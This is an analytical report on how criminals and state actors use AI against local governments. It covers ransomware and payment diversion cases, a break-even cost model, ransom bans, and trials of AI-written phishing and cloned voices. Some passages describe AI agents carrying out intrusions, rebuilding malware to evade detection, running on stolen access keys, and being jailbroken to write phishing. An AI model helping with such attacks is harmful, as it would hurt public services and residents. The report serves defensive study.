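# AI-assisted cyberattacks by criminals and state actors, and the threat to local governments

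## How local governments were attacked before language models

Local governments are the cities, counties, towns, councils and districts that run courts, schools, emergency lines and utilities. Criminals have used computers to extort and defraud them since at least the mid-2010s, and hackers working for foreign governments have also broken into their systems. Since late 2022, when ChatGPT brought language models to the general public, both kinds of attacker have had access to software that can write a plausible letter, explain an error message and produce working code. Newer language models can also run commands themselves. An AI-assisted attack is one in which a language model does any of these things. How much AI changes for a town or county depends on the attacks it already faced, and those older crimes cost little to commit.

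### What attackers want, and why it is weakly guarded

The simplest motive for attacking a local government was to steal its money. Counties pay builders, suppliers and staff on a regular schedule, sometimes sending more than a million dollars in a single transfer. Much of what a thief needs to know about these payments is public, because transparency rules require governments to publish who runs them and whom they buy from. The FBI warned in *Business Email Compromise Actors Targeting State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Governments* (2021) that criminals used this information to tailor their approaches and pose as trusted vendors.

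Cities also hold sensitive records. Residents cannot withhold their details from a city as they might from a shop, and a city's files include information no shop would hold. A breach in Columbus, Ohio, exposed Social Security numbers and possibly the identities of undercover police officers, according to the Ohio Senate.

Local governments also run services that people cannot do without for long, which gives extortionists leverage. The FBI's *Ransomware Attacks Straining Local US Governments and Public Services* (2022) gives this as the reason local governments attract criminals, and describes cases. In January 2022 an attack on one US county disabled the jail's surveillance cameras and automatic doors, and the jail went into lockdown. A year earlier, attackers had reached another county's dispatch, jail management and election files. Water and power utilities also use operational technology,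 the computers that control pumps, valves and switches. These computers are often sold with poor security. *Improving State and Local Government Cybersecurity*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, cites a review of 45 families of such products in which every one had at least one easily exploited flaw. Criminals who attack utilities mostly want money, while state-linked groups may want control of the equipment.

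The FBI found that the local governments hit in 2021 were mainly smaller counties and municipalities, and attributed this to limited budgets. Small governments also far outnumber large ones, which explains part of the pattern, but their security is also weak. According to ITIF, many agencies run decades-old systems that cannot support modern security software, and they leave security to general IT staff who also maintain printers and payroll systems. Some small governments lack even multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. They hire outside vendors to fill the gaps, which exposes them to flaws in the vendors' products. In 2023, criminals used one flaw in MOVEit, a popular file-transfer product, to take data from more than 2,700 organisations. Neighbouring governments also don't always share security resources. Before Pennsylvania set up common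 services, each of its 67 counties had built its own security.

### A ransomware attack, stage by stage

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that only someone with the right key can read them, and the criminals then offer to sell the key. One well-documented crew used a program called SamSam. The FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reconstructed the crew's method in late 2018, in CISA's *SamSam Ransomware*.

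The crew first needed a way in. In early 2016 it attacked server software with known vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an outsider can use to gain access. From the middle of that year it preferred remote desktop connections, the Windows feature that lets an employee operate an office computer from elsewhere. It guessed passwords by machine or bought stolen ones. A bought password has a great advantage for a burglar, since the intruder comes through an approved entrance and looks like staff. (The other common way in was phishing, a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. The FBI listed phishing, remote desktop and software flaws as the top three routes in 2021.)

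Once inside, the crew gained administrator privileges, which let it install software on other machines, and spread to every computer it could reach. No employee had to click on anything. The crew waited to encrypt until it controlled many machines, because a whole network is worth more to its owner than one computer, as security specialist Jake Williams explained in Scientific American's *Urban Bungle*.

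Other groups also copied the victim's files to their own servers before encrypting them, so they could threaten to publish the files even if a city had good backups. This is called data extortion, and it also works without encryption. The FBI reported that when one US county refused to pay in September 2021, the attackers posted its residents' and employees' data online.

In the last stage, the ransom negotiation, SamSam's operators left a note on each encrypted computer directing the victim to a hidden website. Victims who paid in bitcoin usually got the decryption keys. Most of the skilled work in such an attack is in the middle stages, where someone has to work out how an unfamiliar network fits together and what in it matters. Getting in could be as simple as buying a login. According to the CISA alert, SamSam's operators could infect a network within hours of buying one.

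### A payment diversion fraud, stage by stage

The other standard crime is payment diversion fraud, which the FBI calls business email compromise. A criminal gets an office to send a genuine payment to the wrong account, and the office's computers keep running. The criminal finds out who supplies the government and who pays the bills, then either imitates a supplier's email address or breaks into the real mailbox, and sends a short message saying that the supplier has changed banks. If the office updates the record without checking, the next payment goes to the criminal. The office usually discovers the fraud when the real supplier asks where the money is.

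The FBI described four cases of fraud from 2018 to 2020. In the smallest, criminals phished a county's employees for their passwords and redirected their pay, taking about $20,000. A small city lost roughly $3 million to criminals imitating a known contractor. A county sent $1.6 million after criminals took over its vendor's email address and sent a request from it. In the largest case, thieves hacked the mailbox of a finance coordinator in a US territory and used it during the holidays to send new bank details to 146 government bodies. When some recipients questioned the details, the thieves intercepted the questions and answered them. Four of the 146 paid, for a total of $4 million.

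A success rate under three per cent was therefore plenty, and two of the four cases involved genuine mailboxes, so there was no false address to spot. The FBI's precautions included looking for grammar and spelling errors, advice that language models have made nearly useless. Telephoning the supplier on a number already on file would have stopped most of these losses, and it works just as well when the fraudulent email is well written. The criminals' method had hardly changed by June 2024, when the Cleveland Public Library altered a vendor's bank details at an impostor's request and lost nearly $400,000, according to the Ohio Auditor of State's *Cleveland Public Library Sends Nearly $400,000 To Fictitious Vendor* (2025).

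### Tools for sale

Neither crime required an attacker to build everything from scratch. By 2021 criminals were selling phishing kits with ready-made fake pages and message templates, and the FBI warned that these let people with minimal technical skill run fairly sophisticated campaigns. Ordinary phishing already worked well enough. In the US fiscal year 2020, CISA sent more than 40,000 test messages to state, local, tribal and territorial bodies, and recipients clicked on 13.6% of them. A click alone is not a break-in, and CISA's messages may be more or less convincing than criminals' messages, but the figure is a useful baseline for later experiments with AI-written phishing.

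Attackers could also buy access. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Increasingly Exploit The Remote Desktop Protocol to Conduct Malicious Activity* describes an online trade in stolen remote logins, and Secureworks, a security company, found that the SamSam group had used a tool from one such market, xDedic.

An attacker with access to a network could rent the ransomware. In ransomware-as-a-service, developers maintain the program, affiliates use it to carry out attacks, and both share the proceeds. The administrator of one such service, Phobos, pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy in the United States. The Justice Department said its affiliates had attacked more than 1,000 organisations and collected over $39 million. Affiliates can switch services, so shutting one down does not necessarily stop them. CISA noted that RansomHub, a newer service, had recruited prominent affiliates from LockBit and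 ALPHV.

Some of the best hacking tools were free. Security professionals publish hacking frameworks so that organisations can test their own defences, and criminals use them too. Metasploit, first released in 2003, is probably the best known. It packages exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of particular flaws, so that a user can pick one and run it. Relying on public tools even helped the SamSam crew to hide, because Secureworks could not easily tell it apart from anyone else who had downloaded them.

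US prosecutors charged two men, both in Iran, over SamSam. They allege more than 200 victims between late 2015 and 2018, including hospitals and several cities, according to the Justice Department. The deputy attorney general said the pair took over $6 million in payments and caused more than $30 million in losses, as reported by GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster. No court has tried the charges. Still, they set a high bar for claims of uplift, which means what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do with earlier tools. It is alarming if a lone hacker with a language model breaks into a dozen governments, but two people appear to have carried out attacks on a larger scale without one.

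### Atlanta and Baltimore

Atlanta was the best known of SamSam's victims. Between about 10 and 22 March 2018, the attackers infected about 3,789 of the city's computers. The Justice Department's *Atlanta U.S. Attorney Charges Iranian nationals for City Of Atlanta ransomware attack* and Scientific American report that they demanded 0.8 bitcoin to unlock one computer or six bitcoin, worth about $51,000, to unlock them all. The city did not pay. The page that supposedly held the key went offline within days, so a later payment might not have unlocked anything.

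For weeks after a ransomware attack on Atlanta, residents could not pay water bills online or by telephone, and the municipal court could not process traffic tickets, even in person. The permanent losses included 71 of the 77 computers in the city attorney's office, ten years of the office's documents, and police dashboard camera recordings (Engadget, *Atlanta ransomware attack may cost another $9.5 million to fix*, 2018).

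Williams thought the attackers had probably found Atlanta by chance while scanning the internet for vulnerable systems. StateScoop reported that a city audit published two months before the attack had found nearly 100 servers running a version of Windows that Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2015, and that monthly scans had found as many as 2,000 other severe vulnerabilities. Auditors had also told city leaders that the staff responsible had "essentially become complacent", according to CBS News' *Atlanta was warned about vulnerabilities months before cyberattack, audit shows*.

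The $17 million often given as the cost of the Atlanta attack was a forecast, though ITIF reports it as money spent. *Atlanta's ransomware attack may cost the city $17M* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2018) divides the figure into about $6 million in existing contracts for security services and upgrades, and $11 million in potential costs that included new laptops, phones and tablets. The city would eventually have had to replace some of the old equipment anyway. After the indictments of November 2018, the actual bill stood at about $7.2 million, around 140 times the ransom, and was still rising, though insurance was paying back part of it.

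Baltimore fared worse in May 2019, when a group using ransomware called Robbinhood demanded a reported $76,000. The city refused to pay, according to The Record. It lost more than $19 million, according to the Justice Department's *Iranian Man Pleaded Guilty to Role in Robbinhood Ransomware*. For many months, the attack disrupted the online services the city used to collect property taxes, water bills and parking fines. The group then used the damage in Baltimore and in Greenville, North Carolina, to frighten later victims, which suggests that it could still benefit from attacking a city that refused to pay.

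These ratios show that nearly all of the cost comes from rebuilding and lost service, and very little depends on how cleverly or cheaply the attacker got in. If AI made break-ins easier, we would expect more bills of this kind, but we have no strong reason to expect each bill to be bigger. The ratios don't justify paying the ransom, because a city that pays still has to find the security hole, check every machine and replace the worst of them. Some smaller places also paid far more than either city had refused to pay. Riviera Beach, Florida, for example, approved nearly $600,000 in 2019.

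### Cleveland, 2025

An attack on a court does harm that financial losses don't capture well. On 23 February 2025 Cleveland Municipal Court, which handles minor criminal and civil cases, discovered an attack and shut down. For more than two weeks it did little beyond processing criminal complaints and arraigning people already in jail. It reopened on 12 March and postponed the missed hearings by at least another 30 days, according to the statement in News 5 Cleveland's *Cleveland Municipal Court reopens after cyber attack* (2025). One man had spent weeks calling and visiting to try to get his bail money back. Another, Willie Phelps, took time off work for a hearing that he hoped would end a long dispute with his landlord, and found the housing court closed. Nobody had told him, and his hearing was still on the online docket, he said in News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio Cyber-Response Force says 'mission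 ended' at Cleveland Municipal Court last week*.

After reopening, the clerk's office worked from a limited cloud backup system until 24 January 2026, eleven months after the attack, according to the Cleveland Municipal Clerk of Courts' *2026 Clerk of Courts Budget Presentation* (2026) to the city council. Yet the same slides show that the civil division handled 20,538 cases in 2025, almost 2,000 more than the year before. Annual caseloads don't reveal the attack because the harm was delay for particular people.

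Qilin, a group that rents its ransomware to affiliates, claimed the attack, but the court never confirmed this, according to Comparitech's *Ransomware gang says it hacked Cleveland Municipal Court* (2025). Administrators declined to say how the intruders got in or what they demanded. Language models were already in wide use by then, but too little has been disclosed to tell whether AI played a part. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio Auditor issues scathing assessment of Cleveland cybersecurity practices* reports basic security gaps that could explain the attack without AI. The state auditor found that neither the court nor the city's utilities department had a policy requiring multifactor authentication, and that the city was not regularly reviewing its security reports. The court says it has since set up multifactor logins for all employees.

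### Adviser, builder, operator

A language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is an AI system trained on a very large body of text, first to predict what comes next and then to follow instructions. It can answer questions and write programs from descriptions, but on its own it produces only text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. A controlling program gives the model a goal, the model writes a command, and the program runs it and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next command. This loop can continue for hundreds of steps with nobody watching.

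AI can play three roles in an attack. As an adviser, it answers the attacker's questions, such as what an unfamiliar system does, while a human carries out the attack. As a builder, it makes something the attacker uses, such as a lure in good Portuguese or a script to sort stolen files. As an operator, it carries out steps of the intrusion. Real cases mix these roles, and the companies that report on them don't always make clear which ones they saw.

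The distinction matters because each role competes with a different older product. An adviser replaces search engines, criminal forums and more experienced friends. A builder competes with phishing kits and rented ransomware, which were already good, so it may give only modest extra help to a criminal who could afford them. An operator does the work of a skilled intruder in the middle stages of an attack, where the old market offered less. Criminals could buy a password for a county's network, but a person still had to spend time exploring the network afterwards.

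### Five parts of the threat picture

The question "Is the threat worse?" is too vague to answer, and people who disagree about AI and cybercrime are often answering different versions of it. The threat to local governments has five parts, and AI could change any one of them without changing the others.

The first question is who attacks. AI might bring in people who previously lacked the skill, or it might mostly help experienced attackers. The difference would appear in arrest records long before it appeared in the number of attacks. The second question is how often attacks happen. The evidence for this depends on victims' willingness to report, as Cleveland's silence illustrates, and counts of attacks claimed by criminals include false boasts as well as real attacks.

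The third part is speed, which covers the time attackers need to exploit a newly discovered flaw and the time they spend inside a network before doing damage. SamSam went from purchase to infection in a few hours, so a fast attack doesn't prove that AI was used. The fourth part is method. A new method is the easiest change to document, since one well-described case is enough. It is also the easiest to overrate, because the new technique may only give access to a file that a stolen password would have opened.

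The last part is the harm residents care about, when money is lost, records are exposed, services stop and people are kept waiting. The attacker's tools determine only some of it. The rest depends on whether the city kept backups the intruder couldn't reach and how long its courts and billing offices can work on paper. After an attack on the municipal court in Circleville, a small Ohio city, the judge and her staff wrote and filed everything by hand for weeks until they could replace the computers, Court News Ohio reported.

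## Why cheaper attacks could matter most for small targets

A criminal who attacks for money has to cover the cost of failed attacks as well as successful ones. If AI makes attacks cheaper, the change will affect some victims much more than others.

### The break-even payment

Whether a ransomware attack is worth trying depends on the chance of getting into the network (p), the chance that the victim then pays (s), the size of the payment (R) and the cost of one attempt (c). On average, the attacker makes money if

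p × s × R > c

Dividing both sides by p × s gives the break-even payment, the smallest payment that covers the attacker's costs:

break-even payment = c / (p × s)

Suppose attackers get in on one attempt in ten, half of the victims pay, and each attempt costs $20,000 in labour, stolen logins and rented servers. A hundred attempts cost $2 million and bring in five payments, so the payments must average at least $400,000 for the attackers to break even. If the cost of an attempt falls to $4,000, the break-even payment falls to $80,000, which a small town might well be able to pay even if it could never find $400,000.

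Large cities were already profitable to attack before attacks became cheaper. Suppose a city would pay $1 million and a town $100,000. At the old cost, an attempt on the city earns the attacker $30,000 on average, while an attempt on the town loses $15,000. At the new cost, the average profit is $46,000 for the city and $1,000 for the town. The town is now profitable to attack, but the city is still by far the better target. An attacker with time for only a few attempts would spend them all on cities. Towns would therefore suffer more only if attackers also had spare capacity or attacked whatever they happened to find.

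The four quantities also affect one another. A weakly defended town has a higher p, and doubling p to 0.2 would halve the break-even payment again, to $40,000. Asking for more money makes payment less likely. The UK Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment (accessible version)* (2025) cites academic research on this trade-off. A lower break-even payment therefore lets criminals ask for a sum that a town can raise. None of this applies to hackers who want secrets, publicity or control of a water plant, since they can succeed without being paid.

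### Why most possible attacks never happen

This reasoning is older than language models. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley asked why most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year. They argued that attackers who target huge numbers of people have to make a profit across all of them, so they may not find the weakest point in each person's defences, as security experts often assume they will. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. Many technically easy attacks are therefore unprofitable, even when plenty of profitable victims exist.

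In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, which Microsoft put online in 2016, Herley separates attacks by how their costs grow. Bulk phishing is "scalable" because doubling the number of recipients adds very little cost. Other attacks need work on each victim, so doubling the number of victims about doubles the cost. These include phishing that draws on research about the recipient, which may succeed much more often. Herley had already argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that attackers who work victim by victim reach far fewer people, so they have to choose victims worth more than average. An intruder working out how a county's network fits together is in that position. Even with AI, each additional victim adds to the cost, but if the increase is much smaller, the attacker can afford to go after poorer victims.

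Attackers also have to find profitable victims, and they can't tell from outside which ones those are. In one of Herley's examples, one potential target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker therefore has to find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. If cheaper attacks meant that one success in 100 was enough, the feature would only have to be 100 times as common. Local governments are easier to pick out than most targets because they publish their budgets and suppliers, but an attacker still can't tell from a budget whether a town's backups work.

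### Anthropic's version of the argument

In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, applied the cost argument to AI in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic argues that AI lowers the skill and labour needed for each campaign (c) while leaving the potential payoffs (R) largely unchanged. Targets that used to be marginal then become worth attacking, and criminals have a reason to run more attacks with less attention to each.

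The attackers used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and exploiting unpatched equipment, but AI models did much of the scouting of networks, building of tools, breaking in and sorting of stolen data. Anthropic cites breaches completed in two to three hours and single operators handling dozens of victims in parallel. Some attackers didn't pay for the AI because they ran it on access keys stolen from other customers.

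This is good evidence that labour per victim can fall a long way, but weaker evidence about small towns. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical, and it is an inference that less labour will lead to more small victims. The company also found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing the AI's work. In several of the most serious compromises, a human directed every step. If those human tasks are what limits criminals, easier break-ins may increase attacks on small towns less than they otherwise would.

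### Were attacks already cheap enough?

One objection is that criminals had cheap attacks before they had AI. The Home Office says that rented ransomware had already let any criminal cause widespread harm without advanced technical skills. The FBI found that the local governments hit in 2021 were mainly small ones, so many small places were within reach before ChatGPT was released. Further savings may also bring in fewer new victims. If an attempt already cost only $4,000, another fivefold cut would lower the break-even payment from $80,000 to $16,000, adding only the very smallest places.

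The reply is that renting ransomware and using AI reduce different costs. A developer who takes a share of the ransom is paid only when the victim pays, so renting the ransomware adds little to the cost of an attempt. Most of that cost is the labour of getting in and exploring the network, which is the work that Anthropic saw AI models doing. This reply is fair, but the 2021 evidence still stands. AI may be widening a range of targets that already included many small governments.

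### Turning access into money

A more serious objection is that, in Herley's view, criminals struggled far more to turn access into money than to break in. He cites a market where infected computers in rich countries sold for about $100 to $180 per thousand. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves with stolen bank passwords needed "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that the bank can't recover. Each mule could be used for only one or two transfers.

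Cryptocurrency has weakened this limit for ransomware. The Home Office reports that it made payments easier, cheaper and faster to receive. Payment diversion fraud still depends on bank accounts. The thieves who used the hacked finance mailbox wrote to 146 government bodies and took $4 million, or about $27,000 for each body they approached. They would still have made a large profit if each email had cost several thousand dollars. Making the emails cheaper to write would hardly have changed that crime, which depended on access to the mailbox and somewhere to receive the money.

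Negotiation takes time too. If half of the original $20,000 in the invented example went on work that AI can't do, the break-even payment could never fall below $200,000, however cheap the rest became. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) treats the talks as a game in which the attacker has to invest to succeed, and finds that imperfect information is crucial for reproducing attackers' real behavior. AI might help attackers work out how much to ask for by searching stolen files for the victim's budget or insurance policy. Payoffs would then rise, and Anthropic's assumption that they stay largely unchanged would be too cautious.

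But a ransom still needs a willing payer. If s is close to zero, no realistic cut in costs will make the attack profitable.

### Defenders get cheaper tools too

Defenders can use the same models. The UK government has set aside £60 million for a national "Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). If such tools halved an attacker's chance of getting in, the break-even payment would double. But an attacker can start using a new model the day it is released, while each town needs someone to install the defensive tools and act on what they find, and many small governments have no security staff.

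Attackers can also use AI to evade detection. Anthropic describes a state-linked group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt any that had been caught. Detecting a hacker's tools used to slow the hacker down for a while, but Anthropic says capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get around detections faster than defenders can produce them.

Backups reduce a victim's need to pay. Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, modelled organisations deciding whether to invest in backups, and studied how far investment across whole industries could deter attackers. A small town's own backups help it recover, but an attacker who can't see them will respond only to how often victims pay in general. A well-prepared town can therefore still be attacked because its neighbours usually pay. Backups also don't help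 when attackers threaten to publish stolen data.

### Bans on paying ransoms

A government can try to lower s directly by making it illegal for public bodies to pay. In the invented example, a ban that cut s from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the break-even payment from $80,000 back to $400,000, cancelling the fivefold fall in costs.

In November 2021, North Carolina passed the first US state law banning ransom payments by public bodies. The North Carolina General Assembly's *State entities and ransomware payments* forbids local governments to pay, or even communicate with, an attacker who has encrypted data and then offered to decrypt it. The wording does not appear to cover criminals who steal files without encrypting anything. Florida followed in 2022. The Florida Senate's *Ransomware incident compliance* (2023) forbids counties and municipalities to pay or otherwise comply with a ransom demand,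 so Riviera Beach could not lawfully repeat its 2019 payment. The definition in the Florida Legislature's *CS/HB 7055* (2022) also covers demands made to prevent publication of data. StateScoop reported that North Carolina's ban includes schools but Florida's does not. Florida's ban was still in force in autumn 2025, according to *Ransomware incident compliance* in Public.Law's online copy of the state's laws.

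*Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban* (Government Technology, 2022) reports that ransomware hit ten public bodies in North Carolina in the first half of 2022, including two cities and two counties, and that none paid. Publicly known attacks that year were running above 2021 but below the 2020 peak of 17. These numbers are too small to separate the effect of the ban from chance, and the state's chief information officer said it was too early to tell.

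Critics doubted that criminals would notice the law. In the newspaper article that Government Technology republished, John Stark, a security consultant who teaches at Duke University's law school, said that attackers aren't always rational or aware of state laws. Attackers also have little reason to notice a ban that covers few of their targets. If one in twenty targets is under a ban and none of those pays, the average s falls only from 0.5 to 0.475, and the break-even payment rises from $80,000 to about $84,000. An attacker who learns of the ban only after breaking in has already spent most of the money, so might as well send the demand.

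Other critics expected criminals to notice a ban and attack anyway. Brett Callow of the security company Emsisoft argued in The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* (2022) that gangs have an interest in attacking states with bans to discourage other states from adopting them. Allan Liska, an analyst at Recorded Future, which owns The Record, worried that victims would pay secretly. A school, for example, might hide a ransom in a consultant's bill, and the gang could then demand more money to keep quiet about it. Liska's data also suggested that public bodies were already among the victims least likely to pay. If so, a ban can't lower s as much.

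The UK plans to go further. In January 2025 the Home Office consulted on banning ransom payments by the public sector and critical infrastructure, reviewing other victims' payments in advance, and requiring victims to report attacks. On 3 December 2026 the Cabinet Office confirmed that the government would use the National Security Bill to ban payments by councils, schools, hospitals and infrastructure operators. The ban isn't yet law. The announcement didn't mention reviewing payments in advance, and only medium and large organisations will have to report attacks, as Martin reported in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (2026).

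The government won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators covered by the ban, and Martin got no answer when he asked how it would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. This is less of a problem for councils, which are obviously public bodies. A bigger problem is that attackers who don't choose their victims carefully won't avoid councils. The Home Office itself considers ransomware attacks opportunistic, which is why it thinks the risk of criminals moving on to private companies is low.

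Councils may already have been unlikely to pay ransoms, since the Local Government Association (LGA) has long advised them not to and supported a ban. The ban could still make refusal more certain, but councils would still have to rebuild after an attack. Redcar and Cleveland council in northern England put its losses from a 2020 attack at about £8.7 million, according to the Home Office.

### Predictions that data can test

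If cheaper attacks are making small governments worth targeting, those governments should make up a growing share of victims. A rise in total attacks wouldn't show this, since attacks on large cities could be rising just as fast. The fairest measure is the number of victims per thousand governments of each size, compared with the years before AI agents. If attackers adopt AI widely and small governments' share of victims stays flat, the cost of an attempt probably wasn't what kept attackers from targeting them.

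Ransom demands should also fall, but mainly at the lower end. Cheaper attacks give attackers no reason to ask less of a big city, so the average would fall only because more of the victims were small. Payment bans and better backups push demands up by raising the payment an attacker needs to break even. These effects could cancel out and leave the average unchanged, so it would be more useful to compare demands on places of similar size.

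If AI makes attacks cheaper, intrusions should get faster, because labour is a large part of the cost. A few quick cases won't prove much, since the SamSam crew was already fast. To show a change, researchers would need to find a fall in the typical time from entry to theft or encryption. They would also need to compare attacks of the same type, since criminals who only steal data can skip the work of encrypting a network.

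Finally, more attackers should be people with little skill, who would once have had to learn the work or hire someone. Arrests and court files are the best evidence for this. The intrusion itself is a poor guide to the attacker's skill, because Anthropic has found that a sophisticated operation no longer reliably indicates a sophisticated attacker. Phishing kits and rented ransomware also let beginners carry out attacks, so a novice's arrest is evidence about AI only if the court file shows that a language model did something those older products could not.

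## Experiments on what AI adds to phishing and hacking

Researchers can use experiments, rather than real attacks, to measure an attacker's chance of getting in and the work each attempt takes. They have sent AI-written phishing to volunteers, timed beginners working with and without a language model, and let AI agents attack simulated company networks. The most useful tests have a comparison group, because AI's success rate means little unless we know how people or older tools would have done.

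### Personal phishing at four cents an email

In the best-known phishing trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people on and around university campuses and randomly assigned them to four groups. In the group that received an ordinary spam-style email, 12% clicked the link. The click rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

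AI matched the experts, but with about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the 54% is around 20 percentage points either way, so the trial couldn't have detected a modest difference. The emails also differed in how personal they were. The experts wrote one email about research posts to suit their whole group, while the AI wrote to each person using what it had found about them online.

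The clearer difference was in labour. When the researchers did the AI's work by hand for four targets, it took them about 34 minutes per target. The AI did it for about four cents each. Researched phishing used to be one of Herley's attacks whose cost grows with every victim, but AI makes it almost as scalable as spam. The thieves who wrote to 146 government bodies from a hacked mailbox would have needed about 80 hours to research and write a personal email to each by hand. The AI tool would have done it for about $6.

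The click rates are harder to use. Participants had told the researchers what they studied or worked on and were expecting marketing emails, and people at a university have good reason to open an offer of research work. These conditions probably raised the rates. But only 60 of the 101 participants clicked or claimed their $5 reward within a week, so some may never have seen the email, which would have lowered the rates. The 12% rate for the ordinary email is still close to the 13.6% that CISA recorded when it sent test messages to public bodies.

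### Later trials

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, found much lower rates. They sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California, and 12 people clicked, which is 11% of the people but under 5% of the emails. The example they published offers free coffee at a charity event and contains nothing personal except the recipient's name. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which the researchers think made them more careful. The trial shows that AI-written phishing works on some older people, but it can't show whether it works better than human-written phishing because nobody received a human-written email.

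*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails with real phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, but measured opinions rather than clicks. Participants found the AI-written emails more realistic and less suspicious. Personal detail seems to account for much of the difference. Seven of the ten AI emails that people found most suspicious were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten they found least suspicious. Personalisation may also help explain why the free coffee offer did so much worse than the research offers, though the two trials had very different participants.

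### Cloned voices

A payments clerk may trust a phone call more than an email. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Barrington and colleagues (2025) played people real voices and AI clones of them. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were correct about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

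Listeners did worse with recordings of scam calls in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), correctly telling AI from human voices only 37.5% of the time. A group with previous phishing education misjudged an average of 9.6 clips out of 16, so general awareness courses may not help much. Knowing the speaker may not help either. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, many of which found accuracy between 60% and 80%. In one that cloned the voice of a professor the participants knew, however, they recognised the clone in only 37% of cases.

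These experiments tested whether people could recognise a fake voice, and no participant had to decide whether to send money. A clerk who can't recognise a fake voice may still be suspicious when the finance director phones to ask for a change to a supplier's bank details. Calling the supplier on the number on file would also expose the fraud.

### Why more clicks need not mean more break-ins

Several things have to go wrong after an email is sent before an attacker has a working login. The chance that one email produces a login is

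q = d × k × e × b

where d is the chance that the email gets past the mail filter, k is the chance that the recipient clicks, e is the chance that someone who clicks types in a password, and b is the chance that the password gets the attacker in. Multifactor authentication lowers b. If the attacker writes to n people who act independently, the chance of getting at least one login is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

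Suppose an attacker emails all 50 employees of a town, half the emails get past the filter, and half the people who click enter their password. Using the click rates from the 2024 trial, the chance of at least one working login is:

| | Ordinary email (12% click) | AI-written personal email (54% click) |
|---|---|---|
| No multifactor authentication | 78% | over 99% |
| Multifactor authentication that stops 98% of stolen passwords | 3% | 13% |

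Clicks rise 4.5-fold in both towns. In the unprotected town, the chance of a break-in rises by only about a quarter, because ordinary phishing would usually have worked. In the protected town, it rises about fourfold but remains far lower than the unprotected town's risk from ordinary phishing. Everything in this example except the click rates is invented, and 98% would be too high if the attacker could also trick employees into approving the login. After breaking in, the attacker would still have to get from one employee's account to something worth stealing or encrypting.

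AI could also increase or decrease the number of phishing emails that reach inboxes. Heiding and Lermen argue that unique wording gets around filters that look for text already known to be malicious. In the 2024 trial, mail programs did block the first versions of the ordinary email, often because they contained text or links that people had reported as spam. But when Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, to judge 363 phishing emails, most of them AI-written, it flagged 97.25%. A filter that good would cut the unprotected town's risk from AI-written emails to 31%.

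The model raised no false alarms, but the researchers tested it on only 18 genuine emails. That result is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 15%. A filter that hid that many genuine emails would be unworkable for a town clerk.

Criminals can divert payments without a password, so the important barrier is the office's own checking. Suppose a personalized email convinces 54% of clerks and an ordinary one convinces 12%. If the office telephones the supplier before 95% of changes to bank details, the chance of losing a payment is 2.7% with the personalized email and 0.6% with the ordinary one. Without the calls, it would be 54% and 12%.

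### No test on public employees

None of these phishing and voice trials recruited local government employees. Their participants were mostly students and academics, older volunteers, and people who do listening tasks online. In *VIPBench* (2026), a voice-recognition test with 1,290 listeners, 68% of those who gave their details were between 18 and 34. In a 2025 test cited by Heiding and Lermen, Weinz and colleagues sent traditional, QR-code and AI-written phishing to employees of three organisations. This design is the closest to what a county would need. A county could run the same test on its own staff, much as CISA did with ordinary phishing messages.

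The saving in labour should also apply to attacks on local government, since it doesn't depend on who receives the email. Personalisation probably applies too, since AI could find as much online about a finance director as about a graduate student. The 54% click rate probably won't, because payments clerks receive invoices and requests from strangers every day, and it isn't clear whether that makes them easier or harder to fool than students.

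### What AI adds for a novice

*Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025) reports that beginners completed phishing tasks much faster with AI. In a controlled laboratory study, thirty first-year students with no experience of phishing or web programming worked on phishing tasks, some with only the internet and others with AI. The AI group completed 5.0 tasks an hour, compared with 0.43 for the internet group. The internet group had no phishing kit, so the results compare AI with starting from scratch. The gain over a ready-made kit could be far smaller.

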